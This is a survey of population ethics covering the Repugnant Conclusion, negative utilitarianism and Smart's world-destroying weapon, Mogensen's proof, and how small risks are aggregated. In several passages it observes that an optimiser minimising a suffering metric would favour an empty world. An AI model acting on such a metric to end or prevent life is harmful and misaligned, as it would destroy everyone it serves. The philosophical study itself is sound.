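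Knutsson, who defends a suffering-focused view, says that none of Arrhenius's theorems is a problem for views like his. Several of the theorems assume that large enough gains to people whose lives are already worth living can justify making someone else's life worse, even if that life is full of suffering. Knutsson thinks such trades are immoral and that a satisfactory theory shouldn't favour them.

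The results of Spears and Budolfson do not cover every such view either. In an online discussion, *Guillaume_Chauvat comments on Spears & Budolfson*, a reader found it surprising that negative utilitarianism would fail to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in some form. The reply was that rules counting only lives below zero fall outside the result, because they violate the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Even so, a rule that adds up how far such lives fall below zero still implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, since ten trillion lives at −0.1 add up to more than ten billion at −90. (According to Mogensen, people who deny that conclusion may have to accept that some suffering is too deep for any amount of happiness to outweigh.)

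### Giving up completeness

For some pairs of populations, perhaps neither is better and the two are not equally good. Mogensen finds this plausible, and Parfit eventually concluded that "better than" must be imprecise when applied to populations. For example, ten billion excellent lives and a trillion merely decent ones might be too different to rank.

An incomplete ranking still can't satisfy all four conditions, because the proof never assumes that every pair of populations can be ranked. Suppose the original population and the mixed population in step 1 can't be compared. That is compatible with dominance addition, which says only that the mixed population is not worse. But the final population is better than the mixed one, so if the original is at least as good as the final one, it is also better than the mixed one. The two can then be compared, which is a contradiction. To avoid it,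 the original and final populations must also be left unranked. Eckersley proves that for any impossibility theorem with this circular structure, at least two of the comparisons must be left open.

The ranking would then no longer imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but it wouldn't imply that the excellent lives are better either. Someone choosing between the two populations would need another basis for the choice. Mogensen adds that incomplete preferences have well-known problems and paradoxes of their own.

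### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

If dominance addition, inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance are all true, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Some philosophers therefore treat the theorem as an argument for the conclusion. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues for it from what would be better for each individual. Jacob Nebel's earlier argument of this kind relied on the controversial premise that an extra chance of existing with a life worth living is better for a person. Francis does without that premise, and also derives a version of the conclusion from minimal principles of prudence and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall.

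The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* calls the problem one of the cardinal challenges of modern ethics. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, argues that it receives too much attention. The researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that being able to derive the conclusion from plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They do not claim that the conclusion is true, or deny that avoiding it would count in a theory's favour.

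The signatories hold this position for different reasons and reject some of each other's arguments. Some distrust the intuition because people cannot picture trillions of lives and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others think no real policy will ever involve a choice between such populations, so theories that rank them differently may still give the same answer for every decision that matters. Some doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the question to have an answer.

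If nobody can say where zero is, the Sadistic Conclusion is as unclear as the Repugnant Conclusion, because it also depends on which lives are worth living. The total rule is unclear too, since moving the zero up by 0.2 turns the ten trillion lives at +0.1 into lives at −0.1 and changes their total from plus 1 trillion to minus 1 trillion.

In the online discussion *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), one commenter agreed with every claim in the joint statement but thought it was close to a petition, and another saw a hint of social pressure in it. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. The objection is partly fair, because the statement mostly summarises existing arguments. But its central claim does follow to some extent from the theorems, because if every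 ranking must violate some plausible condition, violating one cannot be enough to rule a ranking out.

The statement does not cover the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which matters more for a suffering metric. One of its arguments also applies there, since trillions of slightly bad lives are as hard to imagine as trillions of slightly good ones. But the argument that people mistake drab lives for bad ones does not apply, because the lives at −0.1 are bad. If people imagine these lives as worse than they are, it should be easier to believe that ten trillion of them are worse than ten billion lives of agony, yet most people still find that very hard to believe.

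## Would a minimiser of suffering have reason to end all life?

A world with nobody in it contains no suffering, so it scores zero on a suffering metric, which is the best possible score. If an empty world is among the options, a minimiser will choose it over any population in which somebody suffers, however happy everyone is the rest of the time. The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is based on this result.

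### Popper's remark and Smart's weapon

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when one person has the pleasure and another the pain. He thought that someone who suffers has a claim on our help, but that someone who is doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. He proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

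R. N. Smart (1958) gave negative utilitarianism its name in *Negative Utilitarianism*, where he imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die if the ruler doesn't use it. Using it would therefore reduce suffering, so negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to do so. Smart thought that everyone would regard the act as wicked. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in 1955 against a theory of his own, on which no good can make up for certain evils.

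Smart admitted that his example did not quite work against Popper, who also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. According to Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that he had meant only to offer three rules of thumb for public policy, not a criterion of right action. Magnus Vinding disputes this reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, because Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and did not limit it to governments. But Vinding and Ord agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought it would be uncharitable to read Popper as one (*Negative Utilitarianism*, 1989). The objection therefore applies to a theory that Popper probably never held, but an optimiser built to minimise a measure of suffering would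 follow that theory exactly.

### The argument step by step

Smart's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Using the weapon would lead to less suffering than any other available act.
2. An outcome with less suffering is better.
3. So using the weapon would lead to the best available outcome.
4. One ought always to bring about the best available outcome.
5. So the ruler ought to use the weapon.

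If the conclusion is false, at least one of the premises (1, 2 and 4) is false. Steps 1 to 3 are about what would happen and which outcome is better. Step 4 moves from the better outcome to what one ought to do. Someone can accept the first three steps and still refuse to use the weapon, for example because they believe people have a right not to be killed. Smart's verdict of "wicked" describes an act, so it does not show that step 2 is false. But anyone who thinks a natural event that painlessly ended all life would be a disaster, because of the happiness lost, must reject step 2.

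Step 1 is also open to doubt. Smart compares using the weapon only with not using it, but the ruler might have other ways to reduce suffering. The weapon also kills only humans. Knutsson (2019) points out in *The world destruction argument* that more wild animals could live and suffer as a result, with nobody left to help them. Even if every sentient creature died, others could evolve. But these are doubts about the facts, and Smart could stipulate that no suffering would follow.

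### Killing everyone and replacing them

Smart thought that classical utilitarianism does better, because it counts the happiness in the lives that the weapon would destroy. But in 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a "replacement argument" against it. A classical utilitarian apparently cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have existed, take their place. If the new people would be even slightly happier, the theory requires the killing. Knutsson argues that philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's case, but accept classical utilitarianism, have overlooked this argument.

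The two theories can each require mass killing where the other forbids it. Suppose the future would contain these amounts of happiness and suffering:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Everyone is killed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone is killed and replaced | 1,300 | 300 | 1,000 |

Only negative utilitarianism recommends killing everyone without replacement over letting them live. Killing and replacing everyone would triple the suffering but add even more happiness, so only classical utilitarianism recommends it over letting them live.

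Classical utilitarians might say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than minimising suffering does. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count the situations. Classical utilitarianism can also favour killing everyone without replacing them, if future suffering would outweigh future happiness. Knutsson thinks that most sentient beings fare terribly, and cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They roughly agreed on caged laying hens (−8 and −7) but not on chickens raised for meat (3 and −8). Given disagreements this large, a classical utilitarian cannot assume that future happiness would outweigh future suffering.

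Utilitarians have standard replies to smaller cases such as Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one patient to save five. Knutsson argues that none of these replies helps classical utilitarianism more than negative utilitarianism. Defenders of either theory can say that killing would hardly ever have the best results in practice. They can also say that a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out killing, but both theories would still imply that killing is right whenever it has the best results, even if a well-trained agent would never do it.

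The remaining reply is that the killing would not be so objectionable. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians have the better case here, because people sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but rarely accept killing to create more happiness. But these examples are not very close to Smart's. The vet acts for the animal's own sake, and the officer shoots someone who is threatening others, whereas the ruler kills billions of people who have done nothing wrong and want to live.

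People may misjudge such cases because they cannot picture so many lives. In a section he cut from the published paper, Knutsson (2017) replies that this difficulty would affect both theories equally, and that one can restate the cases with fewer people at ordinary levels of wellbeing.

Knutsson's parallel holds if the complaint is about killing, because both theories accept step 4 and neither counts it as a loss in itself when one person dies and another takes their place. The parallel is weaker if the complaint is about preferring an empty world. Suppose a natural event is about to end all life in a paradise where the only suffering left is one mild headache. A negative utilitarian must hope that it happens, while a classical utilitarian hopes that it does not. If the event would instead replace everyone with slightly happier people, the classical utilitarian must hope for it. That is also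 strange, but there would still be people enjoying the paradise. Knutsson deliberately sets aside the general charge that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight, so his reply does not answer this complaint.

### Ord's objections

Ord raises that objection against four theories. On absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, so it only breaks ties. ("Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.) On the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but beyond a certain amount of suffering, no amount of happiness is enough. On the weak version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more than happiness.

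Ord tests the absolute version by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving people only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Since nobody would suffer, the theory implies that the loss doesn't matter. Against the lexical version, he imagines someone in the utopia pricking a thumb on a rose while enjoying its scent. That version implies that we should sacrifice the whole utopia's happiness to prevent the prick.

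Vinding suspects that readers picture the people in the joyless world missing the joy they have lost, which would be a form of suffering. He suggests imagining instead that neither world exists yet, and that one can create either blissful people or perfectly untroubled ones. He doubts that choosing the untroubled world would be a mistake. This version removes the sense of loss, but people who value joy for its own sake will still choose the blissful world.

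Ord's argument against thresholds uses a long series of pains, each barely milder than the last, much like Norcross's chain from a death to a headache. He concludes that a threshold requires a huge jump in badness or value somewhere, for example between two almost identical pains. Knutsson replies that a threshold can be vague, just as there are bald people although no single hair makes the difference. Alternatively, the value of happiness could have a ceiling. If happiness could never be worth more than 1 million units, it could outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not 2 million. As with bounded aggregation, however, further happy lives would eventually add almost nothing. Vinding objects that Ord assumes values are ordinary numbers that can be added, which lexical views deny. But Norcross's chain relies only on transitivity and comparisons between neighbouring harms.

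Ord's main argument is against all four theories. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on the person's own wellbeing. Everyone would be better off by 5. Under a theory that counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, the trade is worth 10 − 50 = −40 for each person and is therefore forbidden.

Knutsson replies that suffering might also be worse for the person who has it than an equal amount of happiness is good for them, in which case the trade would not benefit anyone. He also doubts that Ord's everyday examples are trades of suffering for happiness, since going to the gym prevents ill health and sprinting for a bus to the theatre prevents disappointment. A purer case would be someone who lets a medical company make them ill for a short time and spends the fee on champagne instead of decent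 sparkling wine. Knutsson finds it reasonable to call this imprudent. But the example suits his argument because the extra pleasure is so small. If the joy were greater, he would have to say that people who willingly suffered for it were wrong about their own good.

### A need for autonomy

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer requires anyone to destroy the world. He replaces suffering with the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. His theory treats both frustrations as equally bad and still gives no weight to happiness. When reducing one party's frustration would increase another's, the theory leaves the final verdict to a wider ethical inquiry.

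Häyry applies this to a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity instantly disappear. Continued existence frustrates people's needs, but humanity can accept that frustration, and if it does, nobody has a duty to prevent it. Anyone who disagrees may persuade others but may not compel them. If everyone freely agreed to let the species die out, Häyry thinks this would be rational, though still not a duty. He is less certain about other animals, but since they generally try to stay alive, he thinks we should cautiously treat this as a will to survive.

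Häyry acknowledges that his deferral rule takes the theory outside standard utilitarianism, because it limits what one may do to reduce the total. The theory gives no answer when people's needs conflict, so an optimiser could not use it by itself in the hardest cases. Häyry seems to treat future people inconsistently. When he argues against having children, he counts the suffering they would experience. In the button case, acceptance by people alive now settles the matter, although future people would also suffer and have not accepted anything.

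### Mogensen's proof

Negative utilitarians choose the empty world because they give happiness no weight. Mogensen shows that people who value happiness can reach a similar ranking. He concludes that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes an outcome worse, however many wonderful lives are added with it. This is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, applied to whole lives.

He uses three structural principles (completeness, transitivity and separability) and two further premises. The first premise denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by holding that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living ("barely bad" lives). The second is that enough bad lives always outweigh good ones, so whatever good lives one adds to a population, also adding enough bad lives makes the overall result worse, even if each is only barely bad.

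The first half of the proof shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. It assumes that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives. Now suppose that one tortured life is no worse than a million barely bad ones. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives are then no worse than two million barely bad lives, three are no worse than three million, and so on. Ten billion are therefore no worse than ten quadrillion, which contradicts the assumption.

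In symbols, X ≻ Y means that X is better than Y, and X ≽ Y that X is at least as good. One tortured life is t, one barely bad life is b, and a plus sign combines populations. The premise is that, for some number m, nb ≻ mt for every n. Suppose that for some number k, one tortured life is at least as good as k barely bad ones:

1. t ≽ kb
2. 2t ≽ t + kb (by separability, adding t to both sides of line 1)
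3. t + kb ≽ 2kb (by separability, adding kb to both sides of line 1)
4. 2t ≽ 2kb (by transitivity)
5. mt ≽ mkb (by repeating these steps)

Line 5 contradicts the premise, so line 1 is false for every k. By completeness, nb ≻ t for every n.

The second half brings in good lives. Let X be any existing population and Y any group of people whose lives are worth living:

1. X ≻ X + Y + nb for some n, because enough bad lives outweigh the good ones in Y
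2. nb ≻ t, from the first half
3. X + Y + nb ≻ X + Y + t (by separability)
4. X ≻ X + Y + t (by transitivity)

Enough barely bad lives would cancel out all the good in Y, and one tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives. Adding both Y and the tortured life therefore makes things worse.

If a tortured life of this kind is bound to occur again, it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody else ever came to exist. Mogensen gives two reasons why this is less damaging than Smart's objection. First, the threshold might be so low that nobody will ever live such a life. Second, his conclusion only ranks populations, so it does not imply that anyone should do anything. People might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which population is better. He still expects many readers to find the ranking unacceptable, and considers which premise they could give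 up.

### What it costs to reject a premise

Mogensen cannot take seriously giving up transitivity, and giving up separability has the same drawback as the average rule. Giving up completeness seems more plausible to him, but it helps little, because only the first half of the proof uses it. The second half still shows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, the future could easily contain that many. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so the expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of living one were less than one in a billion billion.

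The proof fails if someone instead accepts the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as the total and critical-level rules require. Mogensen suggests that his argument may be a reason to accept it.

A compromise is to say that the tortured lives are neither better nor worse than a large enough number of barely bad lives. Given that adding a bad life always makes things worse, this also requires giving up completeness. If the other principles stay in place, they imply the slightly weaker conclusion that ending all sentient life now would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, even if everyone else in that future would be blissfully happy.

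The last option is to deny that enough bad lives always outweigh good ones. Lexical total utilitarianism gives each life two scores, one for things that matter deeply, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for minor pleasures and discomforts. The simplest version adds up each kind of score separately, compares the deep totals first, and uses the minor totals only to break ties. Suppose, writing the deep score first, that an excellent life scores (1, 0), a barely bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−5, 0). Six excellent lives and one tortured life add up to (1, 0), which is better than an empty world's (0, 0), so the good lives can outweigh the torture. But one excellent life and a trillion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1 trillion), which also counts as better than an empty world.

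A cod can produce a million or more young, almost all of which die early, and there are perhaps 10,000 trillion ants. If such short, simple lives are slightly worse than nothing, and enough of them always outweigh good lives, their suffering could easily outweigh all human happiness. People who want to resist this pessimistic view may therefore have to give excellent lives lexical priority, which means accepting that one excellent life can justify any number of slightly bad ones. Lexical priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain.

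### What defenders say about acting on it

Defenders of suffering-focused views have several answers about what anyone should do. Knutsson and Vinding note that many such views include rights or duties that protect life and autonomy, and so in effect reject step 4 of Smart's argument. Some views also count death itself, or the act of destroying, as bad, so an outcome without suffering could be worse if someone reached it by killing than if suffering ended peacefully and with everyone's consent.

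A strict negative utilitarian who counts only experienced suffering cannot give these answers. They can still say that people who stay alive often reduce the suffering of others, and that attempts at destruction are likely to backfire. Häyry notes that a failed attempt could leave more suffering than no attempt would.

Knutsson also argues that negative utilitarians have strategic reasons to cooperate with people who hold different values. They have to share the world, and all of them are more likely to achieve their most important goals if they compromise. He suggests that a negative utilitarian should promote happiness when this requires little sacrifice, since most people care about it.

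He also describes a more speculative argument for cooperation. In a very large universe, many agents may reason in similar ways but have different values. If one of them decides to override everyone else's wishes, that is some evidence that the others will do the same, including in ways the first agent would hate. An agent who takes this evidence into account has a further reason not to kill, whether it wants to minimise suffering or maximise happiness. The argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, on which agents should treat their decisions as evidence of what others will do, even when those decisions have no causal effect on the others.

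Knutsson does not claim that these considerations settle the matter, and he acknowledges others that point the other way, such as the possibility that humanity will spread suffering to other planets. One can also remove the practical reasons from Smart's example by stipulating that the weapon cannot fail, that no life will return, and that the decision will not affect what anyone else does. A strict negative utilitarian would then have to say that using the weapon is right.

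## How should harms be added when the outcome is uncertain?

The ruler in R. N. Smart's example knows exactly what the weapon will do, but most choices only change the chances that people will come to harm. A suffering metric scores such choices by expected suffering, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This method leads back to accepting one terrible harm to prevent enough small ones, which many people reject when they know who will suffer what, even though they weigh risks in their own lives in much the same way.

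Someone who drives to the pharmacy for aspirin accepts a tiny risk of death to get rid of a headache. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) cites a rate of roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. At that rate, if ten million people with headaches each make this reasonable choice, together they exchange an average of one life for relief from ten million headaches.

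An optimiser has to treat the single trip and the ten million trips alike, because the order of addition doesn't affect the total:

Σ_b ( p(b) × Σ_i s(i, b) ) = Σ_i ( Σ_b p(b) × s(i, b) )

Adding up everyone's suffering in each possible outcome and then averaging over the outcomes, weighted by probability, gives the same total as working out each person's expected suffering and then adding over people. Suppose a death counts as 1,000,000 units and a headache as 1. A trip that relieves one headache but carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death adds 0.1 units of expected suffering and removes 1. Ten million such trips add 1,000,000 expected units, the equivalent of one death, and remove 10,000,000.

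### Five million small risks

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used ordinary attitudes to risk to give a shorter argument than his chain from a death to a headache. It has two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours.

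It is plausible that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. On average, five of them would die, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is only about 0.7%. It is also plausible that five million people each running this risk is better than each of them having a day-long headache. A person runs about the same risk in ten car trips, and many people would make ten trips to avoid such a headache. If both claims are true and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million headaches.

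Premise 2 also implies that about five deaths are preferable to five million headaches, which conflicts with the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. The premise seems true when one thinks about each person's risk, but much less so when one thinks about the deaths that will probably result. Norcross therefore needs the further principle that an option that is better for each person before the outcome is known is also better overall.

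Karnofsky, in *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, argues from a principle of this kind in a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. An agent can give one person a day at the beach, give a second person a few hours at the beach, or remove a 1 in 100 million chance that the second person will die young. Driving a few miles carries a larger risk, so the second person would rather have the few hours. A full day for the first person is better than a few hours for the second, so it is also better than removing the risk.

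Karnofsky then replaces one person's certain beach day with a 1 in 100 million chance that 100 million people each get one. He argues that the two are equally good, because someone who doesn't know which of the 100 million they are has the same chance of a beach day either way. So a 1 in 100 million chance of 100 million beach days is better than removing a 1 in 100 million chance of one death. Since the probability is the same in both cases, this implies that 100 million beach days outweigh a death. The utilitarian speaker accepts this even for death by torture, but Karnofsky describes himself as conflicted.

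The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's dust specks. In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the commenter Elliott Thornley imagines everyone choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Either everyone gets a speck for certain, or everyone runs a tiny risk of being the torture victim. If the group is large enough, the risk is so small that everyone would be better off taking it, which means choosing the torture.

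Ibrahim Dagher, who defends bounded aggregation, would not take it. He would rather have a slightly worse speck for certain than enter a world with an even larger crowd and one torture victim. His position is consistent but hard to follow in practice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it would then be wrong to scratch an itchy nose if scratching it raised one's chance of torture by one in a googolplex. Ridding the world of all mild pain would also matter less than slightly reducing the chance of a torture device spontaneously appearing.

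### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes the connection between risk and adding exact. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its premises in terms of prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
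- The moral ranking of prospects obeys it too.
- Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Expected utility theory requires completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Karnofsky relies on this when he removes the shared probability. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. For example, if no pain is better than a headache and a headache is better than agony, then a small enough chance of agony, and no pain otherwise, must be better than a certain headache.

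Given these premises, the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of numbers, one for each person. An example shows why. A coin toss decides whether Ann has a migraine and whether Bob has a broken wrist. In the shared toss, both are in pain if the coin lands heads, and neither is if it lands tails. In the split toss, only Ann is in pain if it lands heads, and only Bob is if it lands tails.

Each toss gives Ann a 50% chance of her migraine and Bob a 50% chance of his broken wrist. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Let V be the moral badness of an outcome, with V(neither) = 0. Expected utility theory then gives:

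½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(only Ann) + ½ V(only Bob)

V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob)

When only Ann's pain is at stake, ex ante Pareto makes the moral ranking agree with what is better for her, even for gambles. V(only Ann) must therefore equal her own utility number for the migraine multiplied by some weight, and likewise for Bob:

V(both) = w_A × u_A(migraine) + w_B × u_B(broken wrist)

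The weights can differ. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that it makes no moral difference who has which level of wellbeing. This principle assumes that one can compare different people's wellbeing.

The theorem is powerful because its premises don't include the claim that harms add up. But people who care about equality may prefer the shared toss, which treats Ann and Bob equally however it lands, to the split toss, which guarantees that exactly one of them suffers. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey calls utilitarianism's indifference to how utilities are distributed its most disturbing feature.

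### Fair chances and the meaning of utility

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that fairness can depend on chances as well as outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob are in equal pain and there is one dose of painkiller. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) lists this conflict among the serious drawbacks of Harsanyi's result.

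A defender of the theorem can count the unfairness as a harm to Bob, which makes the outcomes with and without a toss different. A suffering metric can do this only if Bob suffers from the unfairness. But Diamond's objection does little to support the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a death, since someone can insist on fair tosses and still let enough headaches outweigh one.

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of the aggregation theorem but doubted that it had much to do with utilitarianism. He argued that the theorem's utilities, which come from rankings of gambles, need not measure how well off anyone is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, report his complaint that the theorem does not take a separate measure of each person's welfare and show that these amounts should be added.

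If a 1% chance of a 10-unit pain is as bad for everyone as a certain 1-unit pain, then the larger pain is 100 times as bad as the smaller one on the utility scale, although it contains only ten times as much suffering. Harsanyi's sum uses the factor of 100, so a hundred people with the smaller pain count the same as one person with the larger. The theorem links the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality, but it doesn't determine what either should be.

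Adding up wellbeing itself requires the further claim that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it has higher expected wellbeing. Broome points out that this is implausible at first sight, because it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's wellbeing as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that the other premises already require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that risk neutrality is the natural choice because it is symmetrical. Symmetry is a fairly weak reason to consider a mild pain exactly as bad as an even chance of no pain or twice as much.

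Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting with an observer who already ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare. They assume that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, the welfare numbers must then match the utilities from gambles, and anyone else who satisfies the premises must also use a weighted sum of those numbers. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking can be extended, which fails if people are right to be averse to risks to their wellbeing.

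Even if Sen is right, the theorem conflicts with the view that headaches can never outweigh agony. Once the same scale applies to everyone, any pain has a finite utility, so some number of headaches adds up to more than one person's agony. One could avoid that result by denying continuity, as Dagher in effect does, or by denying that what is better for each person beforehand is better overall.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

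An ex ante approach judges a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand, and an ex post approach judges it by the harms people end up suffering. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) gives a case where the two differ. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five other people could each be protected with one dose, and exactly one of them will otherwise develop the disease. Ex ante, Bernard's near-certain death outweighs any one person's 20% risk. Ex post, one person dies either way, so the claims are equal.

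The difference is especially important for limited aggregation. Voorhoeve's rule, which ignores claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing one, needs to know how strong a claim against a mere risk is. Francis tests the possible answers with several cases, in which full aggregation compares expected harms:

| Choice | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation, ex ante | Limited aggregation, ex post |
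|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 Texans from certain death, or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers die | New Yorkers | Texans | Texans |
| Save Ted, or save 800 people whom a lottery will pick from 8 million | The 800 | Ted | The 800 |
| Vaccinate 100 million children against a non-fatal disease, with a one-in-a-million risk of death for each | Vaccinate | Vaccinate | Don't vaccinate |
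| Protect Ted from a 99% risk of death, or prevent 99 million broken fingers | The fingers | Ted | Ted |

Saving the New Yorkers prevents 800 deaths in expectation, while saving the Texans prevents 100. On an ex ante view, which discounts each person's claim by their risk of dying, a New Yorker's claim is only a ten-thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death, so it is too weak to count. Many ex post views also favour saving the Texans, because there is a 99.99% chance that nobody in New York will die.

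The ex ante approach has its most repellent result in Ted's case. Ted will certainly die without help, while each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the approach requires the agent to save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis makes the result harsher by replacing Ted's life with his left hand and the New Yorkers with a quintillion people in another galaxy, a trillion of whom will die. Each person's risk of death is only one in a million, so the agent must save the hand.

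The vaccine case is a problem for the ex post approach. About a hundred children will die from the vaccine, and if the disease is too mild to be weighed against a death, vaccinating the others is not permitted. Yet the vaccine improves every child's prospects, and any parent who considered only their own child would choose it. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine turns out not to have been in the interests of the children who die.

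### When the victim has no name

People often give priority to identified victims over statistical ones, whose number they can predict but whose names they don't know. One objection is that a statistical victim may already be a particular person. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg or expose 40 million Californians to something that will kill exactly one of them. In one version, the victim will be the only Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, and in another, a roulette wheel will pick the victim at random.

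Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both versions. Steuwer agrees about the genetic case, because a particular person already faces certain death even though nobody can say who it is. In the roulette case, no particular person faces more than a 1 in 40 million risk, so he thinks the government may spare Bob's leg. On this view, a large moral difference depends on when the draw takes place. If a machine has already drawn a name at random, that person has a full claim to protection even if nobody has read the name, but nobody has a full claim while the draw is still to come.

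The roulette case, in which a death is guaranteed, is also close to one in which each Californian is the target of a separate gun with an independent 1 in 40 million chance of killing them. With the guns, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies and about a 26% chance that at least two do. Under an ex post view that protects statistical victims only when a death is guaranteed, the two cases would differ greatly. Steuwer considers that distinction morally dubious, because adding a tiny chance that the roulette ball misses everyone would remove the guarantee.

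Francis's main objection to the ex post approach uses a lottery with 100 million tickets, one of which kills its holder. An agent can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. If Bill is the only player and has one ticket, the agent may prevent the broken fingers, just as people may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. If Bill is one of 99 million players with one ticket each, somebody will almost certainly die, and on the ex post approach the broken fingers no longer count, even though Bill's risk is one in 100 million in both cases.

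Francis concludes that the ex post approach lets the number of other players determine whether the fingers count against Bill's claim. It combines different people's small risks into one strong claim that none of them has. Critics of full aggregation make the same complaint about combining headaches. Otsuka answers that the eventual victim will be a real person, not an imaginary sum of people. This is true, but Bill would be just as real a victim if he played alone and held the fatal ticket.

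### Three attempts at a repair

Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante approach, accepts that an agent should save the 800 people and not Ted. According to Francis, Frick thinks that individual complaints are only one part of morality and usually favour identified victims. Another part concerns how people actually fare, and this can decide the case in favour of the 800.

The difficulty is how to count the reasons in this second part. If they simply add up, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If they follow some form of limited aggregation that handles risk correctly, Francis sees no need for the separate complaints. Frick could reply that complaints still matter when the numbers are close, for example if the choice is between Ted and two people picked by lot. But he would still need a form of limited aggregation that handles risk correctly, and everyone is still looking for one.

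In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend the ex post side. They argue that if an agent knows one option would seem best under full information, whatever that information turned out to be, the agent should choose it now. An agent who knew the names of the 800 New Yorkers the lottery picks would save them rather than Ted, whoever they were, so the agent should make the same choice without knowing their names.

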